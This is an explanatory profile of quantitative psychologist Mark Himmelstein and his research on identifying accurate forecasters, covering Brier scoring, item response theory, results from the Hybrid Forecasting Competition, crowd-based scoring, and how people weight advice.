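# Mark Himmelstein: career and research on forecasting skill

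## Himmelstein's career and the problem he works on

Mark Himmelstein is a quantitative psychologist and an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). He studies how people judge uncertain events, and much of his published work concerns how organisations can identify accurate forecasters quickly. Keeping a record of who was right works, but it can take months or years to learn the outcomes. Himmelstein looks for faster methods and measures how well they work compared with track records.

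On his Georgia Tech profile, Himmelstein writes that people act as "intuitive statisticians" in daily life. He divides his research into two tracks: what makes someone a good forecaster, and how people take advice and revise their beliefs when they get new information. Both apply when a forecaster has to decide how much to trust someone else's forecast.

### Education, posts and prizes

According to the recruitment site AcademicJobs, Himmelstein earned a bachelor's degree in human development from SUNY Empire State College in 2014 and a master's in clinical research methodology from Fordham University in 2018. AcademicJobs is the only source for these two degrees, as his Georgia Tech profile lists only his doctorate. He earned that from Fordham in 2023, in psychometrics and quantitative psychology. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly,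 such as intelligence. His forecasting research draws on that training by treating a person's accuracy as evidence about an underlying trait.

Himmelstein's doctoral adviser was David Budescu, now professor emeritus. Budescu's research interests include human judgment, decisions made with vague information and the pooling of many people's opinions, according to Fordham University's *David Budescu*. Their first joint paper, *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), reported an experiment on coherence. A person's probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, so it is incoherent to put the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. The experiment compared two ways of asking for probabilities. In the direct method, people state a number. In the ratio method, they judge how likely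 one event is relative to another, and the researchers derive the probabilities from those comparisons.

Adjusting the answers to make them coherent improved accuracy in every case, and the more coherent judges were also more accurate. Giving those judges more weight therefore improved the average, by an amount that depended on how the questions were asked and the answers weighted. The gain was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Choosing forecasters by a test presents the same difficulty, since a sign of quality on one set of questions may carry over only partly to another. Himmelstein returned to the idea in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025), which measures coherence with a questionnaire.

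While at Fordham he also belonged to one of the research groups in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a 2018 and 2019 contest funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. His dissertation was about how to measure persuasion without first asking people what they believe. He joined Georgia Tech immediately after graduating, according to Fordham University's *Alumni Profiles for Ph.D. in Psychometrics and Quantitative Psychology*. He teaches statistics there and runs the Subjective Uncertainty and Belief Lab, according to the speaker's biography in the Psychometric Society's *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*.

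*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, won Himmelstein the 2021 de Finetti Award of the European Association for Decision Making. The award is for doctoral students, who must be the main source of their paper's ideas. In 2023, the paper was one of two finalists for the Decision Analysis Society's publication award (Palley, 2023, *2023 Decision Analysis Society Publication Award Recipient and Finalists*). In 2025, his dissertation won the Psychometric Society's *Dissertation Prize*, which goes to at most one dissertation a year.

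### The Forecasting Research Institute

Himmelstein works with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) as an outside collaborator. Fordham's alumni page gives his title as "Academic Affiliate", and AcademicJobs dates the affiliation from 2023. On his profile, he describes a partnership with FRI on several projects, "most notably to develop a test of forecasting proficiency", the Forecasting Proficiency Test. He was not on the core team of six that FRI named when it announced its launch. That team included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments well known, and Ezra Karger, an economist who also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Both have written papers with Himmelstein. A conference poster, *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024), cites one study of the test by Himmelstein, Karger and three others.

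The Forecasting Research Institute has an evident use for such a test. According to *About FRI*, it assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters to consider long-term problems, including AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. The institute has to choose those forecasters, but it may have to wait a very long time to see how accurate they are on such questions.

Himmelstein works on measuring forecasting skill, and other people produced the institute's forecasts about AI. Karger, Zachary Jacobs, Josh Rosenberg and Tetlock, all members of the original core team, wrote a paper of forecasts on existential risk, according to the publication list in the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip Tetlock*. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, has seven authors, and Himmelstein is not among them. He has made no known public statements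 on AI risk or AI timelines.

### Tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Modern forecasting research grew out of a series of tournaments that IARPA began in 2011, in which several research teams forecast the same geopolitical questions. One team, the Good Judgment Project, looked for unusually accurate individuals among its volunteers and called them superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) write in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that the project ranked forecasters by their performance at the end of a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. They advise any organiser with enough resources to do the same, starting with thousands of people, waiting for the outcomes and keeping the top 2%.

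The usual measure of performance is the Brier score. For each possible answer to a question, it squares the difference between the probability a forecaster gave that answer and the outcome (1 if the answer proved true, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. The score runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one. If someone gives a 70% chance to a yes/no event and it happens, the difference is 0.3 for both "yes" and "no", so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way.

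Squaring the errors encourages forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q². This score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p, so forecasters worsen their expected score by overstating or understating their confidence. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

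### Telling skill from luck

A good score on a few questions is weak evidence of skill. For example, one forecaster might say 70% about events that really do have a 70% chance, while a guesser says 50% about everything. The guesser scores 0.50 each time. The informed forecaster scores 0.18 on seven questions in ten and 0.98 on the other three, an average of 0.42. That average is better by only 0.08 points a question, but chance can change the informed forecaster's score on a single question by 0.80, and the guesser has a 30% chance of doing better on any one question. Over ten independent questions, luck typically shifts the informed forecaster's average by about 0.12. Over 100 questions, it shifts the average by less than 0.04, so the 0.08 advantage becomes easier to detect.

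Real questions are messier than this, but a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, writing in the newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, also says it takes about 100 questions to separate consistent accuracy from lucky guessing.

Himmelstein's papers distinguish performance from skill. Performance is how well someone did on particular questions in a particular tournament, and it would differ with other questions. Skill is the stable trait behind performance, and it should carry over to the next tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein define it as "the tendency to display consistently strong relative performance on forecasting tasks", and add that by "talent" they do not mean something mostly inborn. They also distinguish skill from expertise. Someone can be identified as an expert from a résumé alone, but a skilled forecaster must have done well on forecasts that others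 scored. Whether experts are skilled in this sense is an empirical question.

Classical test theory, the older of the two main approaches to psychological measurement, treats an observed score X as the sum of the person's true level T and an error E that varies from one occasion to another (X = T + E). Reliability is the share of the differences in observed scores that comes from differences in true levels. It is calculated as the variance of T divided by the variance of X, where variance measures how widely values spread around their average. Reliability ranges from 0, when the ranking is all luck, to 1, when luck plays no part. Researchers commonly estimate it by dividing the questions into two sets and checking whether the people who did well on one set also did well on the other.

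Studies in this field often report the share of variance explained, which is the square of a correlation. If a test correlates at 0.5 with later accuracy, it explains 25% of the variance in people's accuracy scores. The reliability of those scores limits the share, usually to less than 100%, because no test can predict the noise in them. If their reliability is 0.64, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with them at only 0.8 and explain 64% of their variance. A share that sounds modest may therefore be close to the maximum possible.

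### Questions of unequal difficulty

The Brier score has another weakness as a measure of people's skill. Tournament participants generally choose which questions to answer, so someone who answers only easy ones can finish with a better average than a more skilled person who answers hard ones. Forecasting later can have a similar effect, since most questions become easier as the deadline approaches and information accumulates.

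One remedy is to standardise each score by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the spread of those scores. This corrects for difficulty but still treats every question as equally informative about who is skilled. Item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for educational exams, does not make this assumption. Its models use all the answers to estimate each person's ability and each question's properties at the same time.

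In the common two-parameter model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the average is by convention 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability near b. If a question has b = 1 and a = 2, someone of average ability (θ = 0) has a 12% chance of answering correctly and someone at θ = 2 has an 88% chance, so a correct answer is strong evidence of ability. With the same difficulty but a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence.

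A question's difficulty also determines which people it can be used to distinguish by skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that a very easy math problem cannot separate a moderate student from an excellent one, because both will solve it, but it may separate two weak students.

The IRT model has to be adapted for forecasting tournaments because a probability forecast is not simply right or wrong. The version Himmelstein has used replaces the correct or incorrect answer with a mathematically transformed Brier score, and adds a term to account for how long before the deadline the person made the forecast. Its estimate of skill gives more weight to accuracy on questions that discriminate well. The model still requires outcomes, so it can't estimate skill until some questions have closed.

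### Crowds and the cold start problem

Instead of searching for the best individual forecaster, organisers can average everyone's forecasts. The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of such an average to be more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.32, 0.18 and 0.005, a mean of about 0.17. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.125, which is better than that mean and better than two of the three people. With squared errors, an averaged forecast can never score worse than the mean of the individual scores. Whether it also scores better than most of the individuals depends on people making different mistakes that partly cancel.

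Individual skill still matters when forecasts are averaged. An organiser who knows which forecasters are better can give them more weight or select them for a smaller group. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on the method used to elicit or combine their forecasts.

To use that skill, the organiser has to recognise it in time. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) start from the finding that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, but there is no past accuracy to measure on the first day of a tournament. This is called the cold start problem, and it also affects other systems that predict behaviour from earlier behaviour, such as an online shop with a customer who has not bought anything yet.

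*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a conference talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), used the date Himmelstein would finish his dissertation as an example. The forecast on the slide gave a 15% chance that he would finish before the end of 2022 and an 85% chance that he would finish later. It would score 1.445 if he finished before the end of 2022 and 0.045 if he did not. Fordham University's *List of Alumni and Dissertations* (2024) dates the dissertation to 2023, so the forecast turned out to be good, but nobody could have scored it in 2021 because the outcome was not yet known.

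Some tournaments have questions about events many years away, and the answer can come too late to be useful. At the start or soon after, an organiser does have indirect evidence of skill: how well people do on tests of reasoning, how often they revise their forecasts, and how far those forecasts are from everyone else's.

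## What government tournaments showed about who forecasts well

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) gave Himmelstein the data to compare those early signs of skill with track records as they built up. IARPA launched the competition in 2017, following its earlier program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which the Good Judgment Project had taken part. Its new aim was to combine human judgment with statistical models. Himmelstein, Budescu and Pavel Atanasov, a researcher at the company Pytho, belonged to one of the three competing groups, Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events (SAGE). SAGE's team at the University of Southern California received a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant for the work, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020).

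In ACE, forecasters had some freedom to choose a group. A group with a good reputation could attract better forecasters, so its accuracy might partly reflect who had joined. The HFC assigned forecasters to groups at random at the start of each season. Random assignment gives large groups about the same mix of talent, so a difference in their accuracy is more likely to come from their methods. It also made the cold start problem urgent, because no group could recruit proven forecasters and each had only six to eight months to find out which of its people to rely on.

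The findings about which personal traits go with better forecasting are correlations, as they were in earlier tournaments, because researchers can't assign intelligence or education at random. People also chose whether to take part. All 1,939 people who volunteered for SAGE in 2018 completed the intake tests, but only 559 went on to forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues analysed the 326 who made at least five forecasts.

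### Two seasons with different people

The 2018 volunteers could answer as many of IARPA's 188 questions as they liked, and answered 14 on average. For the 2019 season, SAGE had 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and answered an average of 55 of the 398 questions. A result that held in both seasons would therefore apply to both volunteers and paid workers.

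Each question had two to five possible answers. In about 41% of the questions, the answers had a natural order, such as price ranges for gold. If gold finishes in the top range, a forecaster who put 75% on the range just below was closer than one who put 75% on the lowest, but both can get the same ordinary Brier score. For these questions, the researchers used a version of the score that rewards near misses.

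Before forecasting, the volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on 106 test items. Four tests measured reasoning: one on basic statistics, one on completing number series, one on completing visual patterns, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

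One questionnaire measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to reason against one's own beliefs, and another measured how much people enjoy mental effort. Finally, people took a true/false quiz on world politics and rated their confidence in each answer. Someone whose confidence averaged 80% but who got 70% right was overconfident by 10 points. In 2019 the researchers kept only 36 items: the number series, the statistics questions, the open-mindedness scale and a short version of the quiz.

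### Three ways to estimate skill

A track record is harder to interpret than a test score because people forecast at different times. Whether oil will close above a certain price on 30 June is much easier to judge on 29 June than in April. On HFC questions that lasted at least 12 weeks, average accuracy rose steadily until the end.

Brier scores also have a lopsided distribution, in which a few very bad forecasts can dominate a person's average. Himmelstein and colleagues converted each score B with the formula

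x = 1 − √(B/2)

For a yes/no question, x is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer, so a Brier score of 0.18 becomes 0.7. They then converted x to the scale of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, where 0.5 becomes 0, 0.7 becomes about 0.52 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. They compared three ways of estimating skill from these values.

The simple method averages each person's standardised scores and ignores timing. The hierarchical method estimates all the forecasters and questions together, and treats the accuracy of a forecast as a sum:

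accuracy = forecaster's skill + easiness of the question + effect of the time left + error

The third method uses item response theory (IRT), which gives extra weight to questions that better separate strong forecasters from weak ones. For each question, it uses one expected accuracy for forecasts made long before the deadline and another for forecasts made at the deadline.

### What the intake tests predicted

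Together with age, gender and education, the intake tests explained 14% of the variance between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019. The shorter set of tests used in 2019 was therefore almost as predictive.

Reasoning ability was the most consistent predictor of accuracy. Scores on the number series correlated with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.18 among the volunteers, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy, and at 0.30 among the paid workers. Education was less consistent, accounting for 44% of the explained variance in 2018 and none in 2019. This may be because only 11% of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree or higher, so education had little chance to distinguish between them.

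Some of the 2019 scales were too unreliable to test the ideas behind them. Researchers often check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people's answers to its items go together and near 0 when they don't. The political quiz had an alpha of 0, so it can't show whether political knowledge helps forecasters. The open-mindedness scale had an alpha of 0.24, and its results are also hard to interpret. It had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04 at most), yet the analysis that divided up the explained variance attributed 27% of it to thinking style, which the researchers measured that year with this scale alone.

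### When track records overtook the tests

Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the questions by closing date to see how quickly track records became useful. They estimated each forecaster's skill from the first few questions to close, then from progressively more, and each time tried to predict accuracy on a later set. Their models also included scores on the intake tests, background details and how active each person had been.

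In both seasons, past performance became a more important predictor than the intake tests once about 20 questions had closed. Forecasters hadn't necessarily answered all of those questions. By then, the average forecaster had made 36 forecasts in 2018, counting revisions, but only nine in 2019. Relying more on track records that early may also be premature, because on a measure that penalises a model for each extra predictor, adding track records didn't clearly improve the 2018 model until 60 questions had closed.

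Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was the best single predictor of later accuracy until 40 questions had closed. The model accounted for how many different questions each person answered, so this result partly reflected how often people revised their forecasts. Among the paid workers, who all had to do a similar amount of work, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

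The table compares the intake measures alone with models that added a track record. The variance figures for those models are from when 80 questions had closed in 2018 and 200 in 2019. The correlations come from a stricter test, in which the researchers built the models on earlier questions and used them to predict accuracy on new ones.

| Information used | Variance explained, 2018 | Correlation on new questions, 2018 | Variance explained, 2019 | Correlation on new questions, 2019 |
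|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake measures only | 14% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.21 |
| With simple skill estimate | 34% | 0.30 | 41% | 0.48 |
| With hierarchical estimate | 41% | 0.35 | 48% | 0.54 |
| With IRT estimate | 57% | 0.39 | 53% | 0.54 |

The correlations are less impressive than the percentages. A correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variance in people's observed accuracy, and 0.54 to about 29%. The gap exists partly because the percentages refer to estimated stable differences between forecasters, while accuracy on new questions also depends on luck. The researchers also fitted the models behind the percentages to the same forecasts they used to evaluate them, which tends to exaggerate a model's performance. The correlations are a better guide to how well an organiser could pick people for the next set of questions.

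On those new questions, the IRT and hierarchical estimates were about equally good, and both beat the simple method. Allowing for timing therefore helped, but the extra detail of IRT did not clearly help further. The hierarchical model also ran in seconds, while the IRT model could take an hour or more. Once forecasters had a track record, the intake tests added nothing. The IRT correlations without them were 0.41 and 0.55.

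All the questions were about geopolitics, economics or similar public events, and many required research into unfamiliar subjects. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that past performance might be even more informative in fields the forecasters know well, but they did not test this.

### How much the crowd gained

Himmelstein and colleagues measured how much a crowd gains from weighting its members' forecasts by skill. They ranked people by predicted skill, used the ranks as weights, and compared the result with a plain average on new questions.

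Every set of weights modestly improved on the plain average. In 2018 the plain average had a Brier score of 0.271, and the weighted averages scored between 0.236 and 0.251. In 2019 the plain average scored 0.339 and the weighted ones 0.323 to 0.331. The reported gains in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, were 0.09 to 0.16 in 2018 and 0.04 to 0.08 in 2019. These are all below 0.2, which is a small effect by a common rule of thumb.

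Complicated weights were hardly better than crude ones. In 2018, weights based only on the intake measures lowered the crowd's score to 0.239, achieving about nine-tenths of the best improvement anyone managed. In 2019 they achieved about half of it. This is encouraging for an organiser with no past results to go on, because tests that predict individual performance rather poorly can still improve the crowd's average forecast. However, the researchers used results from earlier questions to decide how much each test should count, so an organiser without such results would have to borrow those weights from another tournament.

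### Other signs of skill

Organisers can also use signs of skill other than intake tests and past accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between accuracy and possible signs of skill from 16 earlier works. The typical correlation was 0.20, excluding measures that use past accuracy. The studies' questions and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, so the two researchers also tested many of the signs on a single dataset from 515 active forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

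They randomly split each person's questions in half. When a sign came from the forecasts themselves, they measured it on one half and compared it with accuracy on the other. In the table below, a positive number means that people who scored higher on that sign were more accurate.

| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 |
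| Small revisions | 0.45 |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from even odds | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Self-reported conscientiousness | −0.13 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.25 |

Past accuracy is the strongest predictor, but the 0.74 correlation is close to the best case because both halves of the data came from the same period. When the Good Judgment Project ranked the same people in consecutive seasons, the rankings correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44. In the HFC, Himmelstein and colleagues compared accuracy on earlier and later questions and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 in 2018 and 0.54 to 0.66 in 2019. Skill is fairly stable, but a recent track record is better evidence of it than an old one.

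Forecasters' behaviour was a better guide to their accuracy than what they said about themselves. Those who revised their forecasts often and in small steps tended to be accurate, while self-rated expertise was unrelated to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore advise organisers who want open-minded forecasters to look at how often people revise and pay less attention to questionnaires. The evidence is correlational, so they don't claim that revising more often would make someone more accurate.

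A well-known distinction between thinking styles also did little to identify good forecasters in an open tournament. In his 2005 study of political experts, Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes' probabilities matched events better. But among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, the correlation between foxlike thinking and accuracy was only 0.08, which was not statistically significant. The distinction may still be useful among experts.

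Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the signs of forecasting skill available before any question closes in one statistical model, and closeness to the crowd's forecast was the most useful. Confident first forecasts and habits of revision also helped, while the reasoning tests added very little. But an organiser can measure closeness to the crowd only after other people have forecast. Until then, tests are among the few signs available.

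In the same data, IRT estimates correlated at only 0.22 with accuracy on the other half of the questions, compared with 0.74 for ordinary standardised Brier scores. Part of this gap arises because the 2023 chapter measured accuracy with standardised Brier scores, which favours a predictor calculated in the same way. The 2021 paper had presented IRT as effective even when people skip most questions, but the chapter recommends simpler scores for such tournaments and suggests keeping IRT for those where most people answer most questions.

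Atanasov and Himmelstein also considered which signs of forecasting skill would suit a public tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting from several months to a hundred years. They expected track records to be of little use at first and the closeness of a person's forecasts to the crowd's to be the most valuable sign. They thought reasoning tests might help screen applicants.

### SAGE's human and machine forecasts

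SAGE used several of these signs in its system, which combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked and how it performed in 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu were among the co-authors.

About 45% of the questions concerned a quantity with a published history, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. For these, software read the question, found the data and extended the past pattern. The system then combined the models' forecasts with people's. It kept the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who had good track records, revised often in small steps or wrote longer explanations. In the most accurate version, a model's forecast had the same weight as the forecasts of eight average forecasters on questions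 with a data history, and of four on other questions.

The team also tested whether seeing a model's forecast helped people. It randomly divided its 547 paid workers into three groups. The first saw charts of past data where available, the second also saw a model's forecast, and the third could also adjust the model. The competition's organisers ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool, who used a different platform without charts or models.

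SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best method using the control group, an improvement of about 10%. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, SAGE was also the most accurate team in the competition's last season. Not all of the improvement over the control group can be attributed to the models, because SAGE's best method combined the control group's forecasts with those of its own forecasters and so drew on a larger crowd. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that SAGE's way of combining human forecasts would by itself have closed about 31% of the gap.

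On average, people who saw a model's forecast were slightly less accurate than the control group. Skilled forecasters, however, did better with a model's forecast than with charts alone. Finding good forecasters therefore still mattered when people had model forecasts to use.

SAGE's models mostly extended past trends, and AI forecasters have since come much closer to matching the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Metaculus had measured a gap of 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level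 with superforecasters, although it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

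## Experiments on scoring against the crowd and on taking advice

In the Good Judgment Project's records, closeness to the crowd's forecast was the most useful sign of skill available before any question closed. But the project's volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, which makes their scores harder to compare. Himmelstein, Budescu and Emily Ho ran an experiment in which everyone forecast the same events at the same times. In separate experiments, Himmelstein has studied what people do with someone else's forecast when they are free to ignore it.

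### Scoring a forecast before the outcome

Crowd-based scoring compares a forecast with the average forecast of other people instead of with the outcome. That average tends to be accurate, so people who are usually close to it are probably accurate too. The idea is older than Himmelstein's experiment. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a 2017 test by Witkowski and colleagues, who scored people against the crowd on 30 questions and then compared them in pairs on other questions. The person with the better crowd-based score was more accurate in about 65% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

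In their 2021 talk, Himmelstein and colleagues presented two such scores. The distance score is the Brier score with the crowd's probability in place of the outcome. If f is the forecaster's probability for one possible answer and c is the crowd's, then

distance score = sum of (f − c)² over all possible answers

The expected Brier score takes the Brier score that the forecast would get under each possible outcome and averages these, giving each outcome the weight that the crowd gives it. The talk applied it to the forecast about Himmelstein's dissertation (15% before the end of 2022, 85% later), whose two possible Brier scores were 1.445 and 0.045. An imagined crowd of experts gave the two outcomes 25% and 75%, so the expected Brier score was

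0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

The distance score for the same forecast is (0.15 − 0.25)² + (0.85 − 0.75)² = 0.02. The two scores look very different, but a little algebra connects them. For a single answer, the squared error is (1 − f)² if the answer proves true, to which the crowd gives probability c, and f² if it proves false. The weighted average is

c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = (f − c)² + c(1 − c)

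Adding up over all the answers gives

expected Brier score = distance score + sum of c(1 − c)

In the example, the last term is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and 0.02 + 0.375 = 0.395. This term measures how uncertain the crowd is, and the forecaster can't change it. A forecaster therefore gets the best possible expected score by copying the crowd exactly. Both scores also rank people in the same order when they answer the same questions and are scored against the same crowd forecast.

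### The five-wave experiment

The researchers recruited 406 people online and asked them for forecasts in five waves, about three weeks apart. The questions covered politics, economics and public health, and included who would win the 2020 US presidential election, the price of Bitcoin on 4 November 2020 and the number of new COVID-19 cases the United States would confirm that day. Participants earned a fee for each wave, and the most accurate won bonuses. Most of the analysis used data from the 175 people who took part in every wave.

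Crowd-based scores agreed fairly well with real accuracy. For single forecasts, the expected Brier score correlated with the actual Brier score at 0.56. When the researchers averaged each person's scores over all the events and waves, the correlation rose to 0.66, because averaging removes some of the luck. In the published figures that Atanasov and Himmelstein report, the distance score also had a correlation of 0.66.

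Those correlations compare two scores for the same forecasts. To test whether crowd-based scores also predict accuracy on other questions, the researchers split the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, expected Brier scores on one group correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on the other, and distance scores at 0.44. These correlations are modest partly because five or six questions measure accuracy poorly. According to the talk, real Brier scores, which require waiting for outcomes, would have predicted accuracy on the other group only slightly better.

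The method can also be useful early. When Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question in the Good Judgment Project's data, closeness to the crowd still correlated at 0.52 with accuracy on other questions. An organiser can calculate this closeness as soon as several people have answered.

### Replacing a crowd with a few people

In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein and colleagues then tested whether the scores could identify individuals "who are as wise as the crowd". After each wave, they ranked everyone by expected Brier score so far and compared the top group's average forecasts in the next wave with the average forecasts of 200 random groups of the same size.

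The top-ranked person was far more accurate than most individuals and about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. But the same person ranked first in every wave, so the result might have reflected one lucky choice. To check, the researchers compared groups drawn at random from the top 50 with groups drawn from the whole sample. The top-50 groups were still more accurate, but their advantage shrank as the groups grew, since a large random group already averages out big individual mistakes.

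The method worked mainly by excluding people who made large errors. It separated poor forecasters from the rest better than it separated good forecasters from excellent ones, and it did not make the full crowd any more accurate. A likely reason is that the Brier formula gives nearly identical forecasts nearly the same score, whatever the outcome, so selecting people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's tends to find people about as accurate as the crowd and no better. The method could still save effort, because an organiser could use a large group to find a few reliable people and then put further questions only to them.

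This part of the experiment was also an easier test than a new tournament would be. Participants forecast mostly the same events in each wave, so the researchers chose people partly by their earlier forecasts of those events. The 462 splits are better evidence that the scores carry over to new questions, though they involve only 11 events from one unusual autumn.

### The accurate dissenter

A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd gets a poor crowd-based score even when right. Himmelstein finished his dissertation in 2023, so a friend who had been certain he would finish after 2022 would have earned a perfect Brier score of 0. Against the talk's imagined crowd, the friend's expected Brier score would have been 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5. That is worse than the 0.395 for the more cautious forecast and the 0.375 for copying the crowd. Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledge this limit, according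 to Atanasov and Himmelstein, who suggest combining crowd-based scores with other measures to find outstanding forecasters.

The preprint *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* offers the partial answer that outcomes can also mislead. When an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 50% still has a 30% chance of scoring better than someone who says 70%. If the crowd's average is 65%, the better forecaster has a distance score of 0.005 and the worse one 0.045, so crowd-based scoring ranks them correctly whatever the outcome. Even an inaccurate crowd gives the right ranking here if its average is above 60%, because it is then closer to 70% than to 50%.

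The preprint uses a simulation to identify conditions in which a crowd's average is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome. It also reports a study in which 894 people made their own forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. In both, crowd-based measures captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. Data from the Good Judgment Project also favored crowd-based scores, which correlated at 0.81 between the two halves of each person's questions, compared with 0.74 for Brier scores. However, part of that consistency could come from a habit of staying near the consensus rather than from skill.

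Crowd-based scoring still underrates an accurate dissenter when the crowd is badly wrong. If the crowd's average in the example is 55%, the worse forecaster gets the better score. Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck in outcomes, but it doesn't help if the crowd makes the same kind of mistake on all of them. A related method, surrogate scoring, is meant to estimate and correct the crowd's errors. In 14 datasets, its scores correlated slightly better with accuracy than closeness to the crowd did.

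Once outcomes are known, an organiser can look for useful dissenters directly. Budescu and his colleague Eva Chen proposed measuring each person's contribution by how much the crowd's accuracy falls without their forecast. Suppose 19 people give an event a 60% chance, one gives it 90%, and it happens. The average of all 20 forecasts is 61.5%, with a Brier score of about 0.296. Without the dissenter, the average is 60%, with a score of 0.32, so the dissenter improved the crowd's forecast. The dissenter would also have had by far the worst distance score. The contribution score needs many resolved questions to separate insight from luck, so it can't solve the cold start problem.

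The Brier score encourages people to report what they believe, but people who know that crowd-based scoring rewards closeness to the crowd have a reason to report what they think the crowd believes. Himmelstein and colleagues found that organisers can openly ask people for a "meta-prediction" of others' forecasts and pay them for getting it right. A later poster, *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, reports a strong connection between accuracy about other people's forecasts and accuracy about events.

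### Measuring how much people use advice

A crowd's average can help the forecasters themselves as well as the organiser who scores them, but only if they use it. Psychologists study this with a simple procedure. A person, called the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The usual measure of the adviser's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

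In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of a judge who starts at 150, sees advice of 163 and moves to 155. The judge moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge copied it.

Average weights in such experiments are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Researchers have usually concluded that people trust their own opinion more than an adviser's and move only part of the way. But an average of 0.3 can come from groups that behave very differently, as these invented groups of ten people show:

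| Group | Ignore the advice | Move part of the way | Copy the advice | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10, each with a weight of 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 5 | 4, each with a weight of 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

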